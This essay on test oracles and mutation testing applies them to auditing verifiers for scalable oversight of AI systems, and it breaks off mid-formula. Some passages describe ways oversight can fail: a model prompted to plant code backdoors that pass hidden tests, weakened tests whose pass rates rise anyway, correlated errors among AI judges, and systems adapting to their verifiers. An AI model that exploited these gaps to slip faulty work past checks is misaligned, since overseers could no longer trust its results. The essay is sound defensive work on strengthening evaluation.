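# The Test Oracle Problem and Mutation Testing as Lessons for Scalable Oversight

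## Test oracles, test adequacy and mutation testing

The test oracle problem is the difficulty of telling whether a program's behaviour on a given input is correct. In mutation testing, engineers measure how good a set of tests is by planting known faults in a working program, one at a time, and counting how many the tests catch. Both ideas were developed in software engineering in the 1970s. They are relevant to scalable oversight, the attempt to supervise AI systems whose work people cannot easily check themselves, because supervisors also have to judge whether passing a test is evidence that the work is correct.

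### What decides that an output is right

A software test runs a program on a chosen input and checks the result. Suppose a function min(a, b) returns a if a is less than b and otherwise returns b. A tester might call min(1, 2) and assert that the result equals 1. An assertion is a line of code that makes the test fail unless a stated condition holds. Programmers collect such tests into a suite and rerun it whenever the program changes.

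The tester knew that the answer should be 1, and that knowledge is the test oracle, the basis for deciding whether an observed output is correct. *The Oracle Problem in Software Testing*, a 2015 survey by Barr, Harman and colleagues, traces the term to work that William Howden published in 1978. In a 1981 passage quoted on the software-testing site DevelopSense, Howden describes the oracle as an external mechanism for checking output. His examples include tables, values worked out by hand, simulated results, and informal descriptions of the design and requirements.

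Barr and colleagues also define oracles formally. An oracle D takes a record of what the tester did to the program and then observed, and returns true or false. For some records D may return nothing, since most real oracles cover only part of what a program can do. The ground truth G is an imaginary oracle that always gives the right answer. D is sound if, for every record a, D(a) implies G(a), so that everything D accepts is correct. D is complete if G(a) implies D(a), so that D accepts everything that is correct. Nobody has G except in trivial cases, so testers usually can't measure D's soundness by comparing it with G.

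The oracle for min is trivial, because anyone can see which of two numbers is smaller. Many programs have no such easy check. Elaine Weyuker's 1982 paper *On Testing Non-Testable Programs* dealt with programs that have no oracle, or whose output takes so much effort to check that in practice nobody will do it. One example is a program that somebody wrote because the answer was unknown. Automation has helped less with oracles than with other parts of testing. In *A Practical System for Mutation Testing*, Jeff Offutt, who designed tools that generate test inputs automatically, saw little hope of automating the decision whether each output is correct.

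### When testing is enough

Even with a perfect oracle, a passing test suite may prove little, because it covers only the inputs that somebody thought to try. If a and b are 32-bit integers, min accepts 2⁶⁴ pairs, and the test above tries one. Edsger Dijkstra remarked in 1972 that testing can show that bugs are present but never that they are absent.

Testers therefore need an adequacy criterion, a rule for deciding when a set of tests is thorough enough to stop testing. *Software Unit Test Coverage and Adequacy*, a 1997 survey by Zhu, Hall and May, expresses this criterion as a function C(p, s, t) of a program p, a specification s and a set of tests t. The function can be a stopping rule, which returns true or false, or a measurement, which returns a number between 0 and 1. A measurement becomes a stopping rule if testers choose a threshold r and stop once C(p, s, t) is at least r.

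The most familiar criterion is coverage, the share of a program's lines, branches or other parts that the tests execute. The call min(1, 2) runs the comparison and the line that returns a, but not the line that returns b, so it covers two of the three statements and one of the two branches. Adding a second call, min(2, 1), runs the other branch and brings both statement and branch coverage to 100%.

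John Goodenough and Susan Gerhart proposed in 1975 that a good criterion should be reliable, so that all test sets satisfying it give the same verdict, and valid, so that for every error some test set satisfying it can reveal the error. As Zhu and colleagues recount, researchers soon found that no computable criterion meets both requirements. Later work showed that, for any given program, every criterion is either reliable or valid. If a criterion is not valid for a faulty program, no test set that satisfies it can expose the fault, so all of them pass the program and the criterion counts as reliable. Agreement between repeated evaluations therefore does not by itself show that any of them can detect the fault, which matters wherever graders cite consistency as evidence of quality.

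Another gap in coverage is that, as Zhu and colleagues point out, measuring adequacy does not depend on whether anyone found the outputs to be correct. A lecture slide from Saarland University's *Mutation Testing* gives an extreme example, a test that has full coverage but can never fail because it runs the program for a while and then asserts that true is true.

### Planting faults on purpose

Mutation testing closes that gap by measuring whether the tests detect small faults planted in the program. Richard Lipton proposed it in 1971 in a student term paper, "Fault Diagnosis of Computer Programs". According to a legend Lipton (2022) repeats in *A Mutation Carol*, the professor, David Parnas, thought the idea was either bad or reasonably clever but not worth a doctorate. DeMillo, Lipton and Sayward (1978) presented the method to a wider readership in *Hints on Test Data Selection*. They argued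 that tests which uncover simple errors often uncover much more complex ones too. On that assumption, small planted faults can stand in for the larger mistakes people really make.

A mutant is a copy of a correct program with one fault planted in it, and the original is its clean parent. A mutation operator is a rule for planting one kind of fault, such as "replace a comparison with a different comparison". A test suite kills a mutant if it rejects it, and a mutant that the suite accepts survives. Some changed copies, called equivalent mutants, behave exactly like the original, so no correct test should reject them. The mutation score is the number of killed mutants divided by the number of non-equivalent mutants.

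*Lecture 2*, a set of course notes, uses the function min to teach mutation testing. Four mutants of min illustrate the method. The first replaces "less than" with "greater than", the second always returns b, and the third always returns a. The fourth replaces "less than" with "less than or equal", which changes the path the program takes when a equals b but not the value it returns. This mutant is therefore equivalent to the original program and doesn't count toward the score.

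| Version of min | Result of min(1, 2) | Result of min(2, 1) | Test min(1, 2) = 1 alone | Both tests | Both calls, assertions deleted |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean parent (a < b) | 1 | 1 | accepted | accepted | accepted |
| a > b | 2 | 2 | killed | killed | survives |
| Always return b | 2 | 1 | killed | killed | survives |
| Always return a | 1 | 2 | survives | killed | survives |
| a <= b (equivalent) | 1 | 1 | accepted | accepted | accepted |
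| Mutation score | | | 2 of 3 | 3 of 3 | 0 of 3 |

The test min(1, 2) = 1 kills two of the three real mutants. The mutant that always returns a survives because a is the correct answer for that input. Adding the test min(2, 1) = 1 kills it and raises the mutation score to 100%.

In this case coverage would have revealed the same gap, since the first test never reached the line that returns b. But suppose the tester had added min(2, 2) = 2 instead. That test also takes the second branch, so coverage again reaches 100%, but "always return a" survives because it also returns 2. The tests run every line and have sensible assertions, yet a function that ignores its second argument would still pass.

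If we delete the assertions from the good pair of tests and leave only the two calls, every line still executes, so coverage stays at 100%. But the mutation score falls to zero because the suite has lost its oracle.

Even this depends on the definition of a killed mutant, which older texts wrote differently. Offutt and Untch, in *Mutation 2000*, and Zhu and colleagues count a mutant as killed when its output differs from the original program's. The tester first confirms that the original's outputs are right, and a tool then compares the two. Under that definition, deleting the assertions changes nothing, because the tool still detects that the original returns 1 where the mutant returns 2. Mutation testing then measures the choice of inputs and assumes that the oracle is correct. *Mutation Testing Advances* (Papadakis, Kintis and colleagues, 2017) notes that the condition for killing a mutant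 varies with what counts as behaviour, and that it can include what the assertions check. Anyone auditing a verifier, meaning anything that accepts or rejects a piece of work, has to count a mutant as killed only when the verifier itself rejects it, because otherwise the audit skips the part most likely to be broken.

What a high score establishes is narrower than it looks. Budd, DeMillo and colleagues (1980), in *Theoretical and Empirical Studies on Using Program Mutation*, describe the method as eliminating the alternatives. Let P be the program, f the function it should compute, D the test inputs, and Φ a set of programs close to P. Two conditions must hold:

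1. P(x) = f(x) for every x in D.
2. Every program Q in Φ either computes the same function as P or gives a different output from P on some x in D.

Checking that P(x) = f(x) requires an oracle, so mutation testing does not eliminate the oracle problem. It also rules out only the faults in Φ. For example, a function that always returns 1 passes the tests min(1, 2) = 1 and min(2, 1) = 1. A suite made up of these two tests would accept the function despite having a perfect mutation score, because that fault was not among the mutants. Adding the test min(5, 3) = 3 would catch it.

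Papadakis and colleagues still think mutation testing has an advantage over coverage because it makes claims about a test suite falsifiable. A suite that misses a certain kind of planted fault will probably miss real faults of that kind too, whereas one can't infer anything definite about any fault from an uncovered line. They compare the method to marking fish, releasing them into a pool and seeing how many turn up in the next catch. Ecologists do this to estimate the number of fish, but how many marked fish they catch also depends on how good the net is. An audit uses the known number of marked fish to measure the net. Researchers have long disputed how well mutation scores or coverage predict the detection of real faults.

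Mutation testing was laborious for decades. Mothra, the best-known early mutation system, had 22 mutation operators, and Offutt counted 44 mutants for a three-statement Fortran version of min. He thought four hours was a reasonable time to spend testing one subroutine, but at that rate an air traffic control system with 100,000 subroutines would take almost 200 person-years. In 2000, Offutt and Untch wrote that industry had failed to adopt the method.

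### Scalable oversight and its verifiers

People who train and evaluate AI systems must also decide what makes an output right and how much checking is enough, but under worse conditions. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) gives two standard definitions of scalable oversight. Amodei and colleagues (2016) defined it as the problem of using limited human oversight effectively to align the training of AI models, and Bowman and colleagues (2022) as the problem of supervising systems that may outperform people at most of the skills a task requires. These definitions emphasize shortages of human time and human ability respectively, which occur together in practice. *Trustworthy Agentic AI* (2026) observes that an agent may act faster than a person can review its work, or outside the reviewer's expertise.

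Several proposed methods for scalable oversight apply the oracle at a more convenient point, but all still need one. In debate, AI systems argue for and against a claim and a human judges the arguments. In recursive reward modelling, learned evaluators take over parts of the judging, in a hierarchy that ultimately depends on human judgement. Process supervision checks the intermediate steps of a piece of reasoning. Iterated amplification, which *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight* (2026) includes in its survey of the field, splits a hard evaluation problem into simpler ones that people can supervise. A debate judge still has to recognise the better argument, and process supervision still needs a person or system to decide whether a step is valid, which *Trustworthy Agentic AI* notes is often impossible in open-ended agent work. As of October 2026, *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate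 Risks from Automated AI Research* reported no known documented case of a frontier laboratory using such protocols in production.

Hidden tests, rubrics and AI judges are more ordinary verifiers, and each of them has an oracle problem of its own.

Hidden tests are tests that graders keep from the system that writes the code. Secrecy stops the system from copying the expected outputs, but it adds no new inputs or better assertions, so a wrong program can still pass them. In *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight*, Engels, Baek and colleagues (2025) prompted a model to insert a backdoor into a correct program. They counted the attempt as viable only if the altered program passed the original hidden tests and gave a wrong output on some other input, which the model had to supply.

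A rubric is a list of criteria with points attached. It resembles an incomplete specification because the grader does not look for what the list omits, and somebody still has to decide whether the work meets each criterion.

An AI judge is a language model that grades the work. *CompassVerifier* (2025) distinguishes objective from subjective judgement. In objective judgement, the model compares an answer with a reference answer that people already accept as correct, so the reference is the oracle. In subjective judgement, there is no such reference, and the model comes close to being the oracle itself. It scores a response, or picks the better of two, on qualities such as usefulness or harmlessness. Software engineers have also begun to use language models for this purpose, but they mostly do not make the model itself the oracle. *LLM-Based Test Oracles* (2026) reviews 83 studies. In 65 of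 them the model writes an oracle, such as an assertion, which some other mechanism then checks, and in 16 the model is the judge.

An AI judge may also return different verdicts on the same work. Barr and colleagues allow for this with a probabilistic oracle, which returns a number between 0 and 1. They show that repeated sampling can give any desired confidence, provided the oracle does clearly better than a coin toss. This condition matters for AI judges because repeated sampling averages out noise but doesn't help catch a kind of error that the judge reliably overlooks.

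A test oracle can err in either direction, and which error does more harm depends on the use. *Honesty Testing of LLMs and AI Agents* (2026) gives an example in which the right answer is especially hard to determine. To judge whether a system's report is honest, a tester needs evidence of what the system had concluded when it reported, and neither the finished task nor the report establishes that. A poor oracle may mistake a factual error for dishonesty or miss a dishonest report.

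### Weak from the start, weakened by a change, or outgrown

An evaluation is weakened if it accepts more wrong results than it used to, or more than its users believe it does. This can happen in three ways, which are worth distinguishing because different measurements reveal them.

An evaluation may have been weak from the start. For example, the test suite with only min(1, 2) = 1 always accepted the faulty program "always return a". Tracking the suite's results over time won't reveal this weakness, because the suite was never any stronger. Detecting it requires an absolute measurement, such as a mutation score on faults that the evaluation should catch.

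A change may also have weakened the oracle. For example, someone might delete assertions to silence a failing test, shorten a rubric to save money, or replace the model behind an AI judge. The pass rate is a poor guide because it may well rise after such a change, just as it would if the systems under evaluation had improved. Scoring the same mutants before and after the change separates the two explanations, because the mutants are unchanged. In the min example, the score falls from three out of three to zero.

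The remaining possibility is that the evaluation stayed the same but the system began to make errors that the evaluation misses. Imagine that the programmers who submit versions of min used to make only the mistakes in the table, and the suite of two tests caught them all. Then a new contributor submits a function that always returns 1, and the suite accepts it. The suite still kills every old mutant, so rescoring it on those mutants gives a perfect score and doesn't reveal the problem. The auditor needs new mutants, modelled on the errors that the current system makes.

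Engels and colleagues tried to measure how well oversight works as the gap between overseer and system widens. They had language models play games in which a guard tries to catch or contain an opponent, fitted chess-style ratings to the results, and calculated how often a chain of overseers would succeed against a system 400 points stronger in general ability. The success rate was 51.7% for debate and 10.0% for spotting backdoors in code, and the backdoor rate fell further for stronger systems. The games used prompted models from 2025 and the ratings rest on simple fitted curves, so the percentages should not be applied to real deployments. The difference between the tasks at the same gap in ability is more informative than either percentage alone.

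### The steps of an audit

To audit a verifier with these tools means working in a certain order, since each step uses what the one before it produced.

1. Choose a basis for the verdict. Decide what will settle whether a piece of work is right, and record where nothing can.
2. Make the mutants and vet them. Start from clean parents that meet the chosen standard, plant one fault in each copy, and throw out the copies that are equivalent.
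3. Score the verifier on mutants and clean parents together. A verifier that rejects everything would kill every mutant, so subtract the rate at which it flags clean parents from the rate at which it flags mutants. The result is its paired discrimination.
4. Find out why each surviving mutant survived. A missing input calls for a different repair from a missing assertion.
5. Check the score against real faults. Tests that kill certain mutants tend also to detect certain real faults, a tendency that researchers call coupling, and the auditor has to establish how far it holds for the work in question.
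6. Put a fixed collection of mutants and clean parents out of reach of everyone who builds, changes or is subject to the verifier, and score the verifier on this sealed set again after every change.
7. Watch for a system that has adapted to the verifier, and add new mutants as its errors change.

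## Choosing a basis for the verdict when the right answer is unknown

Before planting a fault in correct work, an auditor has to know that the work is correct. A glance is enough to check min, but not a program that forecasts river levels or an essay on contract law. Barr and colleagues sort the possible bases for a verdict into four kinds: specified oracles, implicit oracles, derived oracles, and a human who decides when no automatic oracle is available. Of the 694 publications from 1978 to 2012 that they collected, 317 dealt with specified oracles and only 56 with how to cope without an automatic oracle.

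### Four kinds of oracle

A specified oracle compares a program's behaviour with a formal statement of what the program should do, and can judge any behaviour the statement covers. An early system called DAISTS, for example, checked programs against equations, one of which required that adding an item to a stack of data and then removing the top item leave the stack unchanged, unless it was already full. The main drawback is that someone has to write the specification and keep it up to date, and for many programs nobody does. The oracle errs when the specification is wrong, incomplete or too strict. If DAISTS found a mismatch, the fault could be in the program or in the equation. *Programs, Tests, and Oracles* (Staats, Whalen and Heimdahl, 2011) describes an oracle that requires 1⅓ and therefore rejects 1.3334, even though the application needs no greater accuracy.

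The counterparts in AI evaluation are reference answers, hidden tests with fixed expected outputs, and proof checkers. A proof checker can show that a formal statement has been proved, but not that the statement means what its author intended.

An implicit oracle checks for faults that are wrong in almost any program, such as crashes, memory leaks and deadlocks, in which processes wait for one another forever. Testers therefore don't need to know what the program is for, and they can easily run these checks on huge numbers of random inputs, a practice called fuzzing. But the checks miss every wrong answer that doesn't cause such a fault, and they occasionally raise false alarms, since a few systems are meant to crash. In AI evaluation, implicit oracles check that code compiles, that an agent finished in time, or that it didn't delete files outside its own folder, but an agent can pass all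 of these checks without having done the task.

Human testers can draw on norms, informal expectations and knowledge of the field that nobody has written down. They are expensive, particularly when a machine chooses the inputs, because people find random strings harder to judge than realistic ones. They also make mistakes. In one study that Barr and colleagues cite, people judged whether rules that a tool called Daikon had inferred from Java programs were correct, and they misclassified half of the incorrect ones. In AI evaluation, the counterparts of human testers are human raters and AI judges that do the raters' job without a reference answer.

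A derived oracle relies on existing information, such as the documentation, an earlier version of the program, or the program's behaviour on other inputs. Regression testing, for example, treats the previous version as correct. That works while the requirements stay the same, but if the old version was wrong, the oracle will reject the correction. An AI developer who compares a new model's answers with its predecessor's takes the same risk. Derived oracles matter most where nobody knows the right answer, because some of them can find errors without it.

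### Judging the tests and the oracle together

The choice of oracle also affects how useful a set of tests is. Staats and colleagues complained that testing research mostly took the oracle for granted. They built on an older framework by Gourlay, which required only that the oracle accept every correct program, so even an oracle that accepts every program would qualify.

Their own framework has sets of programs P, specifications S, tests T and oracles O. A specification is what the software should really do, which may differ from the requirements document. The predicate corr(p, s) means that program p is correct under specification s, and corrₜ(t, p, s) means that p behaves correctly on test t under s. An oracle o takes a test and a program and returns pass or fail, and it may disagree with corrₜ. Adequacy then depends on the program, specification, tests and oracle together. In mutation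 testing, a set of tests TS and an oracle o are adequate for a set of mutants M if, for every m in M, o(t, m) is false for some t in TS. The oracle itself must reject each mutant, as a verifier must in an audit.

Staats and colleagues show why this matters with a small program that runs in rounds. In each round it outputs the number it stored in the previous round, then reads a new number and stores it. By mistake, it doubles the number before storing it. The inputs are whole numbers from −49 to 50. One test set contains all 100 possible one-round tests, and the other contains a single random two-round test. The table gives the probability that each set detects the mistake.

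| Tests | Oracle checks the output only | Oracle checks the output and the stored number |
|---|---|---|
| All 100 one-round tests | 0 | 1 |
| One random two-round test | 0.99 | 0.9999 |

The doubled number doesn't reach the output after one round, so an oracle that checks only the output accepts all 100 one-round tests. The two-round test exposes the mistake unless its first number is zero. If the oracle also checks the stored number, the one-round tests are certain to find the mistake, while the two-round test misses it if both numbers are zero. Changing only the oracle therefore reverses the ranking of the two sets of tests.

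A claim that one test suite is better than another holds only for a particular oracle. Staats and colleagues point to two influential studies of test suite reduction that reached conflicting conclusions. The conflict is hard to interpret because the studies left out details such as which oracle they used. The same problem can arise with AI benchmarks. A large set of short tasks might find more failures than a few long ones when the judge sees the agent's intermediate steps, but fewer when the judge sees only the final answer. If a team changes its tasks and its judge at the same time, it can't tell whether the new tasks caused a higher detection rate.

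### Checking answers against each other

*A Survey on Metamorphic Testing* (Segura, Fraser and colleagues, 2016) shows how a tester can check a program without knowing the right answer. If a program returns −0.5365 for sin(12), the tester may not know whether that value is right. But since sin(π − x) = sin x for every x, the tester can also run the program on π − 12 and check whether the two results agree, apart from rounding.

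A rule of this kind is a metamorphic relation. It connects two or more inputs x₁, …, xₙ with their outputs f(x₁), …, f(xₙ), and it must hold if the program is correct. The tester starts with an ordinary test, uses the relation to transform its input into a follow-up test, runs both, and compares the outputs. Chen and colleagues introduced the method under this name in 1998. It also works outside mathematics. For example, adding a keyword to a web search shouldn't increase the number of results. This relation held when Segura and colleagues tried it on Google, where "metamorphic" returned about 4.2 million results and "metamorphic testing" returned 8,380.

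A violation shows that at least one output is wrong, though not which one. A pass is much weaker evidence. A function that always returns zero satisfies sin(π − x) = sin x, because both sides are zero. Adding relations doesn't necessarily help, since the zero function also satisfies sin(−x) = −sin x. The relation sin²(x) + sin²(π/2 − x) = 1 rules out the zero function, but a program that computes −sin x satisfies all three relations. Checking it against a single known value, sin(π/2) = 1, exposes the error. Metamorphic relations are therefore safest when combined with at least a few known correct answers.

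AI judges can be tested in a similar way. Suppose a judge is asked to pick the better of two answers. Its choice shouldn't change when the answers swap places, so a judge that always picks whichever comes first will fail the test. But a judge that always picks the longer answer will pass every time, however bad that answer is.

*Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models* (Gorbett, Shaham and Jana, 2026) uses a consistency check to look for errors that two language models share. It pairs each claim with its complement, such as "61 is less than 72" with "61 is greater than 72". Exactly one claim in each pair is true, so a model that accepts both is wrong about one. If two models each accept both claims, they share an error, and nobody needs to know any arithmetic to detect it. The fraction of pairs on which this happens is a lower bound on false agreement, the rate at which both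 models accept the false claim.

Suppose two models both accept the false claim in 10 out of 100 pairs, and in six of those 10 they both accept the true claim as well. The check detects those six. In the other four, at least one model accepts the false claim and rejects the true one, which the check cannot distinguish from a consistent, correct pair of answers.

Across 15 open-weight models and five datasets, the check exposed between 30% and 78% of the shared errors in the models' written answers, after correction for the models' tendency to say yes. Gorbett and colleagues also tested linear probes, simple classifiers that read a verdict from a model's internal activity. The probes, which were trained on both claims of each pair, often got both wrong, leaving no contradiction for the check to find. Training a judge to be consistent can therefore remove the contradictions that would reveal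 its errors without correcting the errors.

### A second program as the oracle

Another way to check a program without knowing the right answer is to have somebody else write a second one and compare the outputs. Davis and Weyuker called the second program a pseudo-oracle. Patel and Hierons (2018), in *A mapping study on testing non-testable systems*, require only that the two programs share some functionality. With three or more versions, engineers can run them side by side and take a majority vote, which is known as N-version programming.

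Some engineers argued that running two independently written versions of a program on a very large number of inputs would make safety-critical software much cheaper to test. They could accept the output whenever the versions agreed, without working out any correct answers. This is reliable only if the versions rarely produce the same wrong output for the same input.

Knight and Leveson tested that assumption in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (1986). They gave students at two universities the same specification for an anti-missile program, which had to decide from radar data whether to launch an interceptor. The students worked separately and were told not to discuss the project. Each program had to pass 200 random acceptance tests, with a different set for each program so that the tests wouldn't remove the same faults from every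 program. Knight and Leveson then ran each of the 27 programs in the experiment on a million random inputs and compared its 241 results per input with those of a heavily tested reference program.

Six of the 27 programs never failed, and 23 were right on more than 99.9% of the inputs. If the programs had failed independently, two or more would have failed together on about 126 inputs, judging by the test statistic that Knight and Leveson report (z = 100.51). Instead, two or more failed together on 1,255 inputs, and eight failed together on two of those. About half of the 45 faults involved more than one program. For example, several programmers forgot that three points also lie on a straight line when the angle between them is 180 degrees. All the shared faults that Knight and Leveson had analysed occurred at both universities.

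The experiment covered one small application, and most of the programmers had little professional experience. Its statistical model also assumed that all inputs were equally likely to make a given program fail, so some of the excess may reflect hard inputs. The cause matters for explaining the result, but much less for using agreement as an oracle, because a shared failure is misleading whatever caused it. Knight and Leveson concluded only that N-version programming might be less reliable than the theory predicted. Some of its proponents criticised the experiment. In *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment*, Knight and Leveson accused them of misdescribing it.

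Ron, Baudry and Monperrus (2026), in *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents*, repeated the experiment with AI agents as the programmers. They combined five agent systems, 23 models and three programming languages, and 48 of the 69 attempts passed the acceptance tests. Two or more programs failed together on 429 of the million inputs, when about 115 would be expected if the programs failed independently. Many of the faulty programs, across different languages and agent systems, calculated the circle that passes through three points when the specification called for the smallest circle that contains them.

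Voting still cut the average number of failures from 387 for a single program to 131 for a group of three. The worst single program failed 10,469 times, and the worst group failed 419 times. But 419 is also the number of inputs on which at least two programs failed together within each language, so voting removed the unusual mistakes but not the common one.

*A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code* (Nogueira, Pattabiraman and colleagues, 2026) found something similar on 224 programming problems with twelve models. A majority vote among five programs raised average reliability from 0.88 to 0.91, 44% of the improvement that independent failures would have allowed. When all the programs came from the same model, that share fell below 30%.

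### When AI judges share their errors

Using one language model to check another rests on the same assumption. Suppose one model wrongly accepts 10% of false claims and the other 5%. If their errors are independent, both will accept the same false claim 0.5% of the time. If the better model's errors are all shared by the other, the figure is 5%, ten times as high. Gorbett and colleagues write the general case as

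FA = p₁p₂ + ρ√(p₁(1 − p₁)p₂(1 − p₂)),

where FA is the rate of false agreement, p₁ and p₂ are the two error rates, and ρ is the correlation between the errors.

*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) measured how often models give the same wrong answer. On one leaderboard of multiple-choice questions, with 71 models, two models that were both wrong chose the same wrong option 60% of the time on average, compared with one third if they had chosen at random. More accurate models tended to share more of their errors, even when they came from different companies and had different designs. Better models make fewer mistakes, but the remaining ones may be harder for another good model to notice.

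Kim and colleagues also showed how this distorts grading. They used one model as the judge, with its answers serving as the answer key for the others. Weaker models received inflated scores because the judge marked their answers correct when they made the same mistakes it did. Models stronger than the judge received scores that were too low, because it marked them wrong on questions it had got wrong itself. The second problem is especially awkward for scalable oversight, where the supervised system may be more capable than its judge.

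Adding judges helps less when their errors are correlated. In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, Kohli (2026) asked nine models from seven families whether one sentence followed from another, contradicted it or did neither. The effective number of independent votes is k / (1 + (k − 1)φ), where k is the number of judges and φ is the average correlation between their errors. With nine judges and a correlation of 0.391, this comes to 2.18. An unlimited number of judges with the same correlation would provide only about 2.6 effective votes.

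The panel was right 72.0% of the time and its best member 71.8%. On two related datasets the best member beat the panel. All nine judges were wrong on 51 of the 1,000 items, when fewer than one would be expected if their errors were independent. These numbers probably overstate the problem for clear-cut questions, because Kohli's answer key was the majority opinion of 100 people and the sample deliberately included many items on which people disagreed. But the pattern also appears on law questions with an answer key. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong option 87% of the time. A vote among 15 models scored 84.3%, below the best single model's 90.5%, although at least one model was right on 98.4% of the questions.

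Choosing judges from different companies is a modest remedy. With one kind of probe, Gorbett and colleagues found that pairing models from different families reduced the correlation between their errors from 0.36 to 0.26, but false agreement fell only from 9.8% to 8.9%. With another kind of probe, false agreement rose slightly. Each model's error rate also matters, so replacing an accurate judge with a less accurate one that differs more from the other judges can make the result worse.

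### When an agent writes both the code and its tests

Coding agents often write both a program and its tests. If an agent misreads the specification, its code may pass its tests even though both are wrong. *Who Verifies the Builder?* (Sion and April, 2026) reports a preregistered study of this arrangement, with the main hypotheses and methods fixed in advance. An agent based on Claude Sonnet 5.5 built three small web-style services, five times each, and wrote its own tests. Sion and April then measured how many of 46 planted faults different sets of tests detected.

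The agent's own tests caught 85.1% of the faults. A verifier based on the same model, which couldn't see the agent's conversation or tests, caught 95.4%. This verifier first wrote tests from the specification alone, then added more after seeing the code and some mutants its tests had missed, so part of its advantage may come from the extra work. A verifier that never saw the code still caught 90.6%. The full verifier did better than the agent's tests on 11 of the 46 faults, worse on one and equally well on the other 34.

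The shared misreading that motivated the study never occurred. The agent's code passed every hidden test in all 15 runs. Its tests were weaker because it hadn't thought of everything to test. For example, one service used a key to stop a repeated payment request from charging the customer twice, and the specification tied that key to the user rather than to the login session. The agent implemented this correctly every time but never tested it, so its tests would still have passed if a later change had broken it.

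A verifier based on a different company's model, GPT-5.5, caught 85.1% of the faults, no more than the agent's own tests. Because the study used only one pair of models, its results can't separate the effect of changing providers from the effect of using a model that was worse at this task. They do show that a fresh start can help even with the same model, and that using another company's model doesn't guarantee better fault detection.

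Independent tests can also be wrong. Between 0.7% and 2.3% of the verifiers' tests rejected correct behaviour, but a single bad test is enough to block a release. Even after Sion and April corrected a defect in their testing software, the full same-model verifier would have blocked a correct program in 8 of 15 runs. An audit that counted only the faults caught would miss these false rejections.

Some disagreements had no right answer because the specification didn't settle them. Sion and April had deliberately left five such points open in one service, including whether an empty payment key was valid. The full same-model verifier raised that question in all five runs, while the agent that wrote the code never did. An auditor needs to list such points before making any mutants, because nobody can say that a change is a fault if it affects only behavior the specification leaves open.

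## Making and vetting the mutants

Once an auditor can tell correct work from incorrect work, the next step is to plant faults in correct work. Mutation testing mostly makes small changes, one per copy of the program, even though programs can go wrong in endless ways and some mistakes affect hundreds of lines. Two hypotheses suggest that small changes are enough.

### Why small faults might be enough

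The competent programmer hypothesis holds that programmers write nearly correct programs. Budd and colleagues assumed that programmers are competent and understand the task well, so even their wrong programs are close to right ones. If so, mutants made by small edits to a correct program resemble the mistakes programmers actually make. Papadakis and colleagues cite some support for this. In one study of code repositories, fixing a defect meant changing three or four tokens (single words or symbols of code), which is a small edit, though many mutants change only one token.

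The hypothesis is harder to apply to AI systems. When coding agents repeated Knight and Leveson's experiment, many of the faulty programs calculated the wrong circle. Each of these programs may have competently solved the wrong problem, and correcting it could take far more than one small edit.

The coupling effect is meant to cover larger mistakes. Offutt restated it as a testable claim that tests which detect all of a program's simple mutants will also detect a large percentage of its complex ones. According to Liu's reading notes on Offutt's paper, a fault is simple if a single change to one statement can fix it, and complex otherwise.

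The function min shows how coupling can work. The function that always returns 1 passed the tests min(1, 2) = 1 and min(2, 1) = 1. It combines two simple faults, returning 1 instead of a and returning 1 instead of b. Neither was among the original mutants, and both would have survived these tests. But any test that kills one of them also kills the combined fault, because the combined fault returns 1 wherever either simple fault does.

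In their 1978 paper, DeMillo and colleagues took tests that were adequate for simple mutants and ran them on more than 22,000 complex mutants of Fortran programs. The tests killed them all. Offutt's later experiments on one class of software faults all supported the coupling effect. Papadakis and colleagues report two more recent studies in which tests killed a larger share of complex mutants than of simple ones. This is plausible because either fault in a program with two faults can make it fail a test.

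But the complex mutants in this kind of research are combinations of simple ones, so the experiments provide little evidence about faults caused by a programmer misunderstanding the requirements. Whether detecting mutants predicts detecting real faults is a separate and more disputed question.

*The Theory of Composite Faults* argues that the coupling effect has no unambiguous definition of a simple fault. It proposes replacing it with the composite fault hypothesis, under which tests that detect a fault on its own will, with high probability, still detect it when other faults are present. Detection isn't certain because faults can hide each other. If a programmer writes "greater than" for "less than" in min and also swaps the two return values, the function is still correct. An earlier mathematical theory of coupling mostly avoided this problem by modelling software as a chain of functions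 that never turn two different inputs into the same output, so a later function can't erase an earlier error. Real programs often turn different inputs into the same output, for example when they round a number.

### From simple rules to realistic faults

Classical mutation operators are rules that a tool can apply without understanding the program. Papadakis and colleagues describe five that researchers usually treat as the minimum set. The first replaces a comparison, as in the mutants of min. The second replaces an arithmetic operator, such as plus with minus, and the third replaces a logical connector, such as "and" with "or". The fourth replaces a value with zero, its absolute value or the negative of its absolute value. The fifth makes a small insertion before or after a variable or condition, for example to add one or to reverse true and false.

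Even these crude rules expose gaps in tests. *Mutation-Guided Unit Test Generation with a Large Language Model* (Wang, Xu and colleagues, 2025) describes a date-checking function that rejects a day in April if it is less than 1 or greater than 30. An operator changes "less than 1" to "less than or equal to 1", so the mutant rejects 1 April. A language model's tests for this function tended to try day 0 and days well inside the month, which the original and the mutant treat alike. For another function in the same study, a model's tests covered every line and branch but killed only 4% of the mutants.

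Engineers have added operators for particular kinds of software and faults, including security flaws, memory errors and excessive energy use. One group derived 38 operators for Android apps by studying real Android faults. The number of mutants grows quickly, so testers often run only a random sample. In one experiment that Papadakis and colleagues cite, using 10% of the mutants missed about 26% of the faults the full set would have helped to find, and using 60% missed about 6%.

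Language models can plant faults that no simple rule would produce. *Boosting LLMs for Mutation Generation* (Wang, Deng and colleagues, 2026) describes SMART, a system that looks up similar cases among 130,000 real bugs and shows them to the model as examples. In one case, the model replaced a call that counts a dataset's rows with one that counts its columns, a mistake a programmer might well make. The researchers also trained models on 13,760 mutants that earlier work had found to be coupled with real bugs. On 1,991 Java bugs, the tests that exposed the real bug also detected SMART's mutants in 92.6% of cases, compared with 57.9% for the better of two earlier methods that used language models.

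It is tempting to conclude that mutants should look as much like real bugs as possible. Ojdanic, Garg and colleagues (2023), in *Syntactic Versus Semantic Similarity of Artificial and Real Faults in Mutation Testing*, tested this idea on 592 real faults in Java programs, using four tools that plant faults in very different ways. They measured how similar the code of a mutant and a real fault looked, and compared this with how similarly the two behaved. For behaviour they used the Ochiai coefficient,

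|F₁ ∩ F₂| / √(|F₁| × |F₂|),

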